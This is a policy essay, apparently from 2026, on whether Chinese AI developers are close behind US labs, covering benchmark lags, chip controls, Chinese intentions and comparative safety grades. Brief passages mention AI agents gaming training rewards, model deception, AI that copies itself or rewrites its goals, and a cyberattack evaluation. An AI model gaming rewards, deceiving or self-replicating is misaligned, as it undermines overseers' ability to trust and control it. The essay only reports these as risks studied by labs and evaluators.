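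CAISI's results follow this pattern. GPT-5.5 and V4 both scored 96% on one set of competition mathematics problems, but on CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and V4 scored 44%. Averaging over many easy tests will make almost any two strong models look alike. Some of the fall in Stanford's figure since 2023 is probably real catching up, and some may come from tests that have become too easy to separate the leaders. Matched dates are the better guide for judging the closeness premise because they express the gap in months.

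### From R1 to Kimi K3

DeepSeek's R1 was a reasoning model, meaning it worked through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had introduced the first such models four months earlier, in September 2024. In Epoch's data, R1 scored 139.3, above o1-mini (136.6), one of those first models, but below the full version of o1 (142.7), which OpenAI had released a month before R1.

Other Chinese companies followed DeepSeek. In November 2025 CAISI found Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model so far, though only modestly better than an earlier DeepSeek model and still behind the leading American models. CAISI took it as a sign of growing depth in the Chinese industry. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models, including the food-delivery company Meituan. If one or two of them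 fail, others can take their place, so the premise that Chinese developers are close behind no longer depends on DeepSeek's success.

By CAISI's measure, V4 did not shorten the lag, since the American frontier had already typically led the Chinese one by about eight months. Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced on 16 July 2026, probably did shorten it. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (weights), which made it by far the largest open-weight model at the time. By scaling01's count, it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 tests Moonshot chose, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12.

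Independent assessments of K3 varied. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reported that it came close to the top of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of economically useful work. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought its test results probably made it look better than it was in practice. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested its hacking ability for *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

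| Way of measuring Kimi K3 | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Votes on front-end coding | Axios | Ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Intelligence Index, scores on one day | *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* | 57, against 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Fable 5 |
| Intelligence Index, matched dates | scaling01 | 1.2 to 1.6 months behind |
| Preliminary ECI score, matched dates | scaling01 | 4.4 to 5.3 months behind |
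| Overall judgement | Mowshowitz | At least 4 months behind, probably about 6 |
| Simulated attack on a company network | UK AISI and CAISI | 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models |

Matching dates on the two indices gives lags that differ by a factor of three or four. scaling01 prefers the ECI because more than half of the Intelligence Index consists of agent tasks and short programming problems, and because that index does not adjust for how hard each test is. K3 did worse than a seven-month-old version of GPT-5.2 on a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch uses. The ECI figure is tentative, since scaling01 calculated it from the few results available soon after the announcement. But it roughly agrees with Mowshowitz's guess, and five months is a more plausible lag for K3 than six weeks.

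K3 was clearly weaker at cyberattacks, one of the dangers that make people worry about who has AI. UK AISI and CAISI gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside Google's Chrome browser. K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while the best American models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. It completed the 32-step network attack once in ten attempts, compared with six and seven times for the two best models. The evaluators ran the American models with their safeguards off, so the results measure raw ability rather than what an ordinary customer could get from those models.

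Epoch's data for 2026 also suggest that the lag has narrowed a little. Since January, the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. Epoch also puts this gap at 8 points, or nearly seven months of progress at the frontier's average pace. Both figures can be right if the frontier moved unusually fast in early 2026.

### Was China ever years behind?

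In popular accounts, the gap has shrunk from years to months to weeks. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, writes that some experts put the American lead at three years or more in late 2022, that it fell to months, most notably with DeepSeek's R1, and that it seemed to fall to weeks in July 2026. Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University, estimates in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) that China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek emerged and two to three months behind after its breakthrough.

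Epoch's record contradicts the estimate that China was two or three years behind in 2023. Since then, the lag has averaged seven months and never exceeded 14. The estimate of years came from experts' impressions, while the estimates of weeks come mostly from rankings of models on a single day, so comparing them makes a change of method look like a change in the lag. The experts may have meant something broader, such as China's ability to invent new methods or make its own chips, and China may well have been years behind on those. But the closeness premise is about who could soon have comparable systems, and by that standard China was closer in 2023 than most people thought.

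The lag has shrunk less since then than the headlines suggest, from about seven months to perhaps five at the time of K3. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, disagrees, and argued in a report that K3 had overturned the conventional view of a six-to-eight-month lag, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. He sounded less sure when he spoke to Chow in July: "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on."

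### Chips and unreleased models

Chinese developers mainly lack computing power. The US has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and American companies can also spend far more. The Next Web reports private AI investment of $285.9 billion in the US and $12.4 billion in China.

Chinese developers' shortage of chips has mattered surprisingly little so far. By Epoch's estimates, xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train Grok 4, and Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴, or one eighty-sixth as many, to train Kimi K2.5. K2.5 came out six months later and scored slightly higher (148.2 against 147.4). Epoch calls its figure for Grok 4 speculative, but even if it is several times too high, Moonshot reached a similar score with far less computation. Catching up takes less computation than leading, partly because the leader has already shown what works. Chinese developers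 also train on the outputs of American models to offset the shortage of chips, as AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reported.

Chinese developers have also found ways around the controls. They can rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad without importing any. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), chips abroad were crucial to developing Kimi K3. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a New York Times report that a company named Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Malaysia.

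Some chips are also smuggled. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified that he now believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Export figures omit smuggled chips, so they can understate China's computing power.

An American rule in force since 19 November is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in data centres abroad. According to KIberblick, suppliers need a licence to send such chips to a foreign data centre if it gives companies from China and other embargoed countries more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide.

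This limit is tight. By a rough calculation, 750 H100s would take about seven months to repeat the training of Kimi K2.5 and more than 50 years to repeat that of Grok 4. Each H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that, so 750 would do about 3 × 10¹⁷ a second.

Chinese chips could eventually fill the gap. Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on them, according to Gul. But Yu Xiaohui, the former head of a Chinese state research academy, complained in China Daily that Chinese chipmakers often use different software systems, so developers have to spend time adapting their models to each. The largest models may be especially hard to build. A commenter on *On Kimi K3* argues that a model in the class of Anthropic's Mythos probably needs either larger groups of tightly connected chips or a newer type of memory. This is only a reader's comment,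 but it would explain how Moonshot could match last winter's American models and still struggle to match the next generation.

All of these lags compare released models, and the strongest American ones may not be on sale. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, but the company released it only in April, and then only to selected organisations. scaling01 estimated its ECI score at 161, against 155.5 for K3. Extending the Chinese trend suggested that a Chinese model would reach 161 around March 2027, 11 months after that release and more than a year after Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally. Extending the individual trends of Moonshot and Z.ai, another leading Chinese developer, suggested they would reach it in late December 2026. Chinese companies may be holding back models too, but scaling01 thinks American companies test theirs more thoroughly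 before release, which could add another month to the lag. The lag is therefore probably longer when unreleased models are included.

### A record low and a widening gap

Two opposite claims circulated in the autumn of 2026. In October China Daily, a state-owned newspaper, reported that China's AI performance gap with the US had fallen to a record low of about 3%, citing Bloomberg Intelligence, a research arm of the financial news company. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that the same analysts had put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June.

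The latest fall followed the release of a compact DeepSeek model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the model scored 74.2% on a software engineering test, against 74.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 73.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Differences of about a point mean little, and these are DeepSeek's own figures, but a score level with those two models is still impressive for a compact model.

By the end of November, coverage of Chinese developers had become more pessimistic. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall behind by up to nine months. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* described a sudden American clampdown on methods Chinese companies had long relied on.

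These claims are compatible because Bloomberg Intelligence was describing models already out in September, while the later reports concern future models. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but has fallen behind schedule, partly because American companies have become better at preventing distillation, according to anonymous sources in The Business Times. The new chip rule could delay it until 2027. Moonshot expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its computing power abroad.

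If each of Moonshot's models is five months behind on the day of its release, the company's lag grows by a month every month until the next one arrives. With a release every six months, the lag ranges from 5 to 11 months and averages 8. With a release every 12 months, it ranges from 5 to 17 months and averages 11. On these assumptions, doubling the interval would add three months to Moonshot's average lag even if its next model is no further behind on release than K3 was. The effect on China as a whole would be smaller because other Chinese companies release models in between, though the chip rule applies to them as well.

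So far, the evidence for a widening gap is a missed date and some forecasts from insiders. US chip restrictions give Beijing more reason to speed up work on its own chips, as experts said in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026). The restrictions may therefore widen the gap for a year or two but narrow it later.

### What a seven-month lead is worth

Mowshowitz wrote that K3 was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models, "but the months are denser now". Epoch AI found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on the ECI grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two years before, so a lag of the same number of months now means a larger gap in capability.

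METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, measures the length of task that a model can succeed at in half of attempts, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. In early 2025, it estimated a doubling time of about seven months.

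If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every D months, a model that is L months ahead can complete tasks 2^(L/D) times as long. When doubling took seven months, a seven-month lead meant tasks twice as long. Doubling now takes 3.6 months, so the same lead means tasks about 3.8 times as long. METR found that the best public models can complete tasks of up to 27 hours, so a model seven months behind would manage about seven hours. A five-month lag like K3's gives a factor of about 2.6, so Chinese developers could go from seven months behind to five and still be further behind by this measure than when doubling took seven months.

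The calculation assumes that Chinese models follow the same curve a fixed number of months later, that the doubling time stays constant over that period, and that a lag on general indices also applies to METR's tasks. K3's results on cyberattacks suggest that a general lag does not apply to every field. A model that can complete tasks 3.8 times as long does not give its owner 3.8 times the military or economic power, and nobody knows how task length translates into either.

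The lag is still short enough to support the closeness premise. If American developers stopped and Chinese ones carried on as before, a Chinese company would probably have models as good as today's within about a year. But a short lag also limits how long the leader can delay without losing its lead. A developer that was four to eight months ahead and delayed six months for safety work would end up anywhere from two months behind to two months ahead, if its rivals kept their pace. The extra year or two that Amodei hopes for is longer than the whole lead. Even a three-month wait now means forgoing a 1.8-fold increase in task length, compared with 1.3-fold when task length doubled every seven months.

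If China's closeness is a reason to build quickly, it also means that there is very little time to build carefully. A longer lag should allow more time. If the November rule does push Chinese developers further back, it will create some of the breathing room that Amodei described to the Senate in 2023. A developer that justifies its work as keeping frontier AI from worse hands would then have to explain why it was not using that time to build more carefully.

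## Whether China is trying to build the same thing and would go on alone

Chinese developers could be a few months behind without trying to overtake anyone, and they might slow down if the leaders did. The intent premise therefore needs separate evidence. It combines three claims: that China's government seeks general or superhuman AI, that Chinese companies seek it, and that either would continue at full speed if American developers slowed. There is good evidence that the companies seek it but only weak evidence that the government does. Chinese officials, executives and advisers have said a lot about slowing down, but nothing has yet tested what China would do if American developers slowed.

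### Beijing's plans and spending

In 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. Its main strategy today is the AI+ Initiative of August 2025, which promotes the use of AI in industry, science and public services. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that the initiative never mentions AGI or superintelligence. Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, told a panel at Davos in January 2026 that it emphasises adoption over AGI. The initiative aims for AI agents to reach 70% penetration by 2027 and over 90% by 2030, according to Digital Watch's *China’s AI+ Economy* (2026).

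The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China's legislature approved in March 2026, mentions AGI. The draft included a pledge to "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence", in the English wording of Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026). Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) called it the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI.

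People disagree about how much the phrase means. Luong's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, explains that the Chinese term covers broadly capable AI and does not equate it with human intelligence. In the comments on *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter noted that the same Chinese words have appeared in AI plans since 2017. The reply was that a five-year plan matters more because it sets top-level priorities that usually affect promotions. Xinhua, a state news agency, chose the English term itself, so translation alone cannot account for the phrase. But a promise to explore paths is a much weaker commitment than a deadline or a budget. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* concludes from the brief, careful wording that Beijing is still concentrating on nearer-term applications, and Caixin's *Why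 Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) found the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued".

China also spends much less. Luong cites estimates that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google spent at least $350 billion on AI capital investment in 2025, while China's major cloud providers spent less than $40 billion. Another estimate puts the Chinese figure at $98 billion, so the four American companies spent roughly four to nine times as much. Some of China's public support goes towards making AI cheap to run and use. Three regions have offered to cut cloud companies' power bills by up to half, and Beijing subsidises access to existing models.

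Low spending is only limited evidence of China's aims, because China cannot freely buy the best chips. Luong leaves open whether China emphasizes adoption by preference or out of necessity. A government that badly wanted AGI but lacked chips might write much the same plans. Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American labs have 10 to 100 times as much computing power as Chinese companies, which use most of theirs to serve customers, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*.

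A Chinese government seriously pursuing AGI would also have a strong reason to pool the chips it had. Transformer found no concerted government move to do this, and considers it a necessary step for any serious state-led AGI effort. The lack of a central programme is therefore better evidence than the low spending that China is not making such an effort. It also fits what Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer, that the Communist Party asks what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals in five years' time.

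### What Chinese companies are after

The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) have all said they want to pursue AGI, according to Transformer. In ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, Z.ai's chief scientist recalled that the company grew out of its founders asking in 2019 whether machines could think even a little like humans. According to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Z.ai co-founder Jie Tang told Elon Musk on X in June 2026 that China would have a model on a par with Anthropic's Mythos before the end of the year.

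Moonshot would hardly have trained a model as large as Kimi K3 if it were interested only in cheap applications. Its president, Yutong Zhang, also sat on the Davos panel about AI+, Beijing's adoption drive, according to Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy*, so taking part in that drive evidently does not stop a company from pushing the frontier. Chang (2026) reported in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* that Chinese developers were moving further into very large models despite American restrictions, helped by lower costs and eager investors.

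Chinese researchers disagree about what AGI is. Zhu Songchun, who leads a Beijing AGI institute, doubts that scaling up language models will produce it. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, argue that true AGI must be able to act in the physical world. But the leading start-ups are building much the same thing as their American counterparts. After an interview with Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing safety consultancy Concordia AI, the host of The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* thought that both countries have mission-driven start-ups using nearly the same methods to advance frontier AI.

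Limited funding restricts how far Chinese AI companies can get. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, including its stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. But a smaller budget doesn't make the companies less serious about building AGI, and their aims may be enough to support the worse-hands argument. If one of them builds a very powerful model, Beijing could take it over even if the government never had an AGI programme.

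### Is there a race?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at Cambridge, calls the US–China race for global dominance largely a fiction. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him as writing that "a race needs at least two competitors trying to win." He and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt AGI is imminent, that nothing like a Manhattan Project is under way, and that the real race is between American companies. Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* likewise describes Anthropic and OpenAI as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down without some assurance about the other.

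The Transformer article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so it is not independent support. But several specialists quoted in the article agree with much of the diagnosis, and Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) also found that talk of a race oversimplifies two different sets of goals.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not think an AGI race is under way either. They define an actor as racing if its main motive in developing AI is to reach AGI before others. Under this demanding standard, a Chinese company that trains ever larger models to make money is not racing, but it could still build the system that the worse-hands argument is about. Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence is therefore a good answer to politicians who claim that Beijing is sprinting towards AGI, but a much weaker one to a developer who says only that somebody in China will build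 it.

A company that wants only to match last winter's best American product will reach each level of capability a few months after the leader, whatever it thinks or says about AGI. USCC's *China Bulletin April 2 2026* (2026) notes accusations that Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai used large-scale distillation to develop their models. In September three American security agencies made a similar charge against Chinese developers. China's Commerce Ministry called the charge groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

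Official plans can also change faster than a five-year cycle suggests. Days after K3's release in July, Xi Jinping gave a major speech on AI in Shanghai, and ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* discussed whether Beijing might let companies carry on freely, restrict the strongest models to selected users as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, or nationalise the industry. Washington's policy shifted quickly after Mythos, and Beijing's could do the same after a Chinese equivalent. That possibility is a reason to keep watching, but it isn't evidence that Beijing's plans have changed.

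A secret programme is harder to rule out, but Americans have raised false alarms before. In 2017 Altman warned American intelligence officers of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in public funding so that OpenAI could compete, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites. One official later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that Western observers have tended to overestimate Chinese progress, and that wrongly believing the race is close could push a project's leaders to take catastrophic risks.

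China could more plausibly hide an AI project that trails the American frontier than one meant to overtake it. A government could easily conceal the few hundred advanced chips needed to repeat the training of Kimi K2.5 over several months. An attempt to overtake the frontier would probably need far more chips, and would compete for them with companies that already complain of shortages.

### How China answered the calls to slow down

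Amodei's September essay called for both pacing and continued limits on China's access to chips. Chinese officials responded mostly to the limits. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and said all parties should work together on AI. The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quoted Chinese experts who thought Americans on both sides of the pacing debate wanted to contain China. *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (Global Times, 2026) added that the companies asking for a slowdown were still buying computing power and preparing to go public.

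None of this shows whether China would slow down on equal terms, because nobody had offered it such terms. Under Amodei's plan, democracies would slow down only as far as their lead allowed, so China would remain behind throughout. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with him that the US cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society described Beijing's difficulty to the Associated Press, asking what cooperation would look like if the US wants help with safety while restricting China's computing power.

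Xu Zhijun, a rotating chairman of Huawei, gave a more direct answer in October. He said that people in China probably feel the risks of AI much less than Americans do, and that Chinese developers must first catch up. Once they do, he expects them to see the dangers as the leading American companies do, according to *美国巨头们呼吁放缓AI开发* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). Huawei sells AI chips, so it has a commercial interest in more AI development. But if Xu is right, keeping Chinese developers behind also delays the point at which they see a reason to slow down. His prediction has some support, since the leading American companies did call for pacing once their models alarmed them. But they did so only after years of going as fast as they could, and Chinese developers might do the same.

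Senior advisers were equally unwilling to slow down when they met in Hong Kong on 2 December. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, rather than powerful people with vested interests, though he also called for mandatory reporting of AI incidents. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set. If he is right, Gao's rule could come too late, because regulators would have to identify dangerous systems before anyone knew which ones were dangerous.

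These advisers do not decide Chinese policy, but their views make it hard to believe that China would slow down merely because American companies had asked it to or had slowed down first. China's behaviour would be better evidence, but so far there is very little. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei disclosed the delay only on 30 November, so Chinese companies have hardly had time to respond.

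Chinese developers would probably go on alone, but more slowly. For roughly half a year they could use approaches that American models had already shown to work. After that they would have no stronger American models to learn from, and would have to find new approaches themselves with far less computing power. The slowdown might be modest if their own models could do much of the research.

### How sure a developer has to be

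Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing might make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible. However, racing can be the better choice even without certainty. In their prisoner's dilemma, each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, and a side that holds back alone gets 0. Suppose China always races if the US does, and races with probability q if the US holds back. The US then gets 2 from racing and an average of 3 × (1 − q) from holding back, so racing is better if q is more than one third.

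If a race between the two is so dangerous that it is worth only 1 to each, racing is better only if q is more than two thirds. The numbers are arbitrary, but the more dangerous the race, the more confident one must be that China would go on alone for racing to be the better choice. Gao's and Xu's remarks might persuade someone that q is above one third, but showing that it is above two thirds would take much more evidence, particularly if China were offered equal terms.

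### Whether American racing creates the intent

The probability also depends on what Americans do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to if the idea of a race takes hold. Chinese readers follow the American debate. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026) describes how an influential WeChat account earnestly summarised Amodei's essay on AI's dangers the day after he published it in January 2026.

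Talk of a race can also weaken the people in China who favour caution. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. Sacks told Transformer that a Chinese participant at a meeting there said this made things very hard for those in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single anecdote, but American rhetoric could plausibly change Chinese policy in this way. Export controls may have a similar effect by making dependence on the US look dangerous.

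But American racing cannot be the whole explanation. China set its goal of AI leadership in 2017, and Transformer identifies that plan as the origin of American fears of losing a race. Zhipu's founders were asking whether machines could think in 2019, well before ChatGPT. Chinese companies also have ordinary commercial reasons to want better models. American behaviour more likely strengthened their ambitions, or Beijing's interest in them, than created either.

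The order of events offers some evidence on whether Beijing is reacting directly to American race talk. If it were, its plans should have changed after the Action Plan. The AI+ Initiative came out a month later and didn't mention AGI, but officials had presumably drafted most of it already. The Five-Year Plan, which came out eight months after the Action Plan, did include a line about AGI, but AI had improved a great deal by then, and that could have prompted the line by itself.

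A cleaner test would be a visible American slowdown with no new pressure on China's chip supply. Observers could then check whether Chinese training runs became smaller or less frequent, and whether Beijing started to pool computing power. But in autumn 2026 American developers talked of slowing down just as their government tightened the chip rules. If Chinese developers now slow down, the cause could equally be restraint or a shortage of chips, and if Beijing starts a crash programme, it could be responding to the restrictions or carrying out an existing plan.

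## Whether the rivals would be worse hands

A close and determined rival is a reason to build only if it would handle frontier AI worse than the developer making the argument. Outsiders can roughly measure a developer's carelessness by reading what it publishes and testing what it releases. A terrorist group would plainly be worse hands than any company, so the useful question about malice is which developers' models would help such a group, which again depends on how careful those developers are. Whether AI would be used to oppress people depends more on governments than on developers, and no test of a model can settle it.

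The answer also depends on who is making the argument. Anthropic and xAI can point to the same Chinese competitor, but their own records are very different.

### Grades for nine companies

The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators, from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. They relied on public documents and press reports up to 3 June, and on a survey that five of the companies answered. They graded against fixed standards rather than ranking the companies, and the institute averaged the grades into a score from 0 (F) to 4 (A).

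| Company | Country | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US | 2.01 | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | D+ | D- | F |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | F | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | F | C- | F |
| xAI | US | 0.65 | D- | F | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
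| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74, a difference of about one grade. Anthropic and xAI, both American, are two full grades apart, so nationality is a poor guide to how careful a company is. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could use these scores to argue that Z.ai would be worse hands, but xAI could not honestly do so.

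The three leading companies have a much weaker case against one another. In 2015 Altman wanted someone other than Google to build advanced AI first. Eleven years later, OpenAI's score is 0.27 above Google DeepMind's, which is less than the difference between a C and a C+.

The grades are lowest for existential safety, which covers plans and research for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities. No company did better than D+. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate", and several thought that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing towards AI that improves itself. The comparison premise is weakest here, because a more careful developer is only slightly better if it cannot control the system either. The difference between a D+ and an F might still prevent a disaster, but the grades don't measure the probability of one, and nobody knows how much a higher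 grade reduces the danger.

Half a year earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found a substantial gap between the same three leaders and the rest, which included Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies. Since then, Meta's grade has risen from D to D+, while xAI's and DeepSeek's have fallen from D to F. But Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Meta, like the three leaders, has weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause.

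The index has limits as evidence. The institute campaigns for restraint and chose the graders, though they include Yi Zeng and were given a guide to Chinese regulation so that they would not judge Chinese companies by Western norms. The index also omits Moonshot, which released China's strongest model of the summer.

### Poor practice or poor disclosure

Companies decide what outsiders see, and the Future of Life Institute warns that this makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. Comparing two of the institute's own grades can partly separate them. The risk assessment grade depends heavily on what a company documents about its testing, while the current harms grade depends more on how models behave in tests run by others and on what has happened to users.

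Converted back into numbers, the American companies' grades for risk assessment average 1.8, while the Chinese companies score zero. For current harms, the American average is 1.5 and the Chinese average is 1.4. Much of the Chinese deficit is thus in work that companies have to disclose themselves, and there is almost no gap where outsiders can examine the results.

That is somewhat encouraging about Chinese models, but American products probably attract more scrutiny from lawyers and reporters, so more of their failures become public. Reviewers marked xAI down over reports that its Grok chatbot had mass-produced sexual images of children, and in assessing OpenAI and Google DeepMind they cited lawsuits linking chatbots to suicides. A model's decent everyday behaviour is also weak evidence that its developer would notice if the next model could help someone make a biological weapon. Noticing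 that requires a kind of testing that no Chinese company in the index has shown it does well.

The research firm SemiAnalysis looked for published safety test results for 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), it could match results to only 31 models, and only nine of those had results by launch day. The 3.6% figure is less damning if many of the releases were small variants of other models, and there is no comparable count for American companies. The lack of results at launch is more worrying, because once an open-weight model is out, a bad result comes too late to stop the release.

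Companies may also test their models privately, and some public results don't name the models tested. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, invites Chinese companies to register for safety evaluations. Its earlier tests found high risks in Chinese models, most of them anonymised, according to ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported that in another round of tests, a state-affiliated think tank found that most coding models lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for hacking. Unpublished testing is better than none, but these results give no reason to assume that it would make Chinese developers look better.

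### What the companies do before release

None of the three Chinese companies in the index has published a safety framework, the kind of document in which OpenAI and Anthropic set out their thresholds. Z.ai promised to publish one when it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit. Mistral made the same promise and has not kept it either. The reviewers gave companies without a framework a little credit for signing such commitments, though one reviewer dismissed the commitments as "generic and used only as a reference".

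The three companies differ in their other safety work and in what they disclose. Z.ai was the only one to answer the institute's survey, and the reviewers credited it with some safety research and some precautions for models it uses internally. Alibaba disclosed more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave, and has safety staff in the team that builds its Qwen models and in a company-wide security team. DeepSeek has explained some aspects of its training in detail. According to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, the company said that the web pages it trained on contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but that it had not included them on purpose. Outsiders know much less about how DeepSeek decides that a model is safe to release.

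Moonshot made the most concrete change. In October 2026 it said it had removed hacking-related material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro while keeping the model's general coding skills. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) quotes the company's aim of not releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The change is a sacrifice, because some customers want hacking abilities for defence. But Moonshot's rule still allows it to release any hacking ability that another developer already has, including one that American companies keep behind safeguards. A week earlier, the Chinese government had proposed export controls on AI tools for creating malware, so Moonshot may have been anticipating the law.

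Other companies moved in the same direction that autumn. Headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* mention a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance, and DeepSeek's work to stop AI agents from gaming the rewards used to train them. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, argues that safety is becoming harder for China's AI industry to treat as a side issue. If these practices last, the comparison with the leading American developers will become less one-sided, especially as the Americans have loosened their own promises.

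China does have a detailed safety framework, but it comes from a research institute, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which published it with Concordia AI in 2025. It covers seven dangers, including hacking, biological and chemical weapons, deception by the model, and AI that copies itself. Each danger has a yellow line for early warning and a red line that marks an intolerable risk. A developer can deploy a model below the yellow line with routine monitoring. A model between the lines needs stronger safeguards and tighter control over who uses it, and if a model crosses the red line, the developer should suspend development or deployment. When researchers applied the framework to recent frontier models, none crossed a red line.

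This closely resembles OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds. It would matter much more in the comparison if DeepSeek or Moonshot promised to follow it. The laboratory does have a way to gain influence, since its director, Zhou Bowen, chairs a new national group on AI safety standards. At the group's first meeting, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to AI Safety in China.

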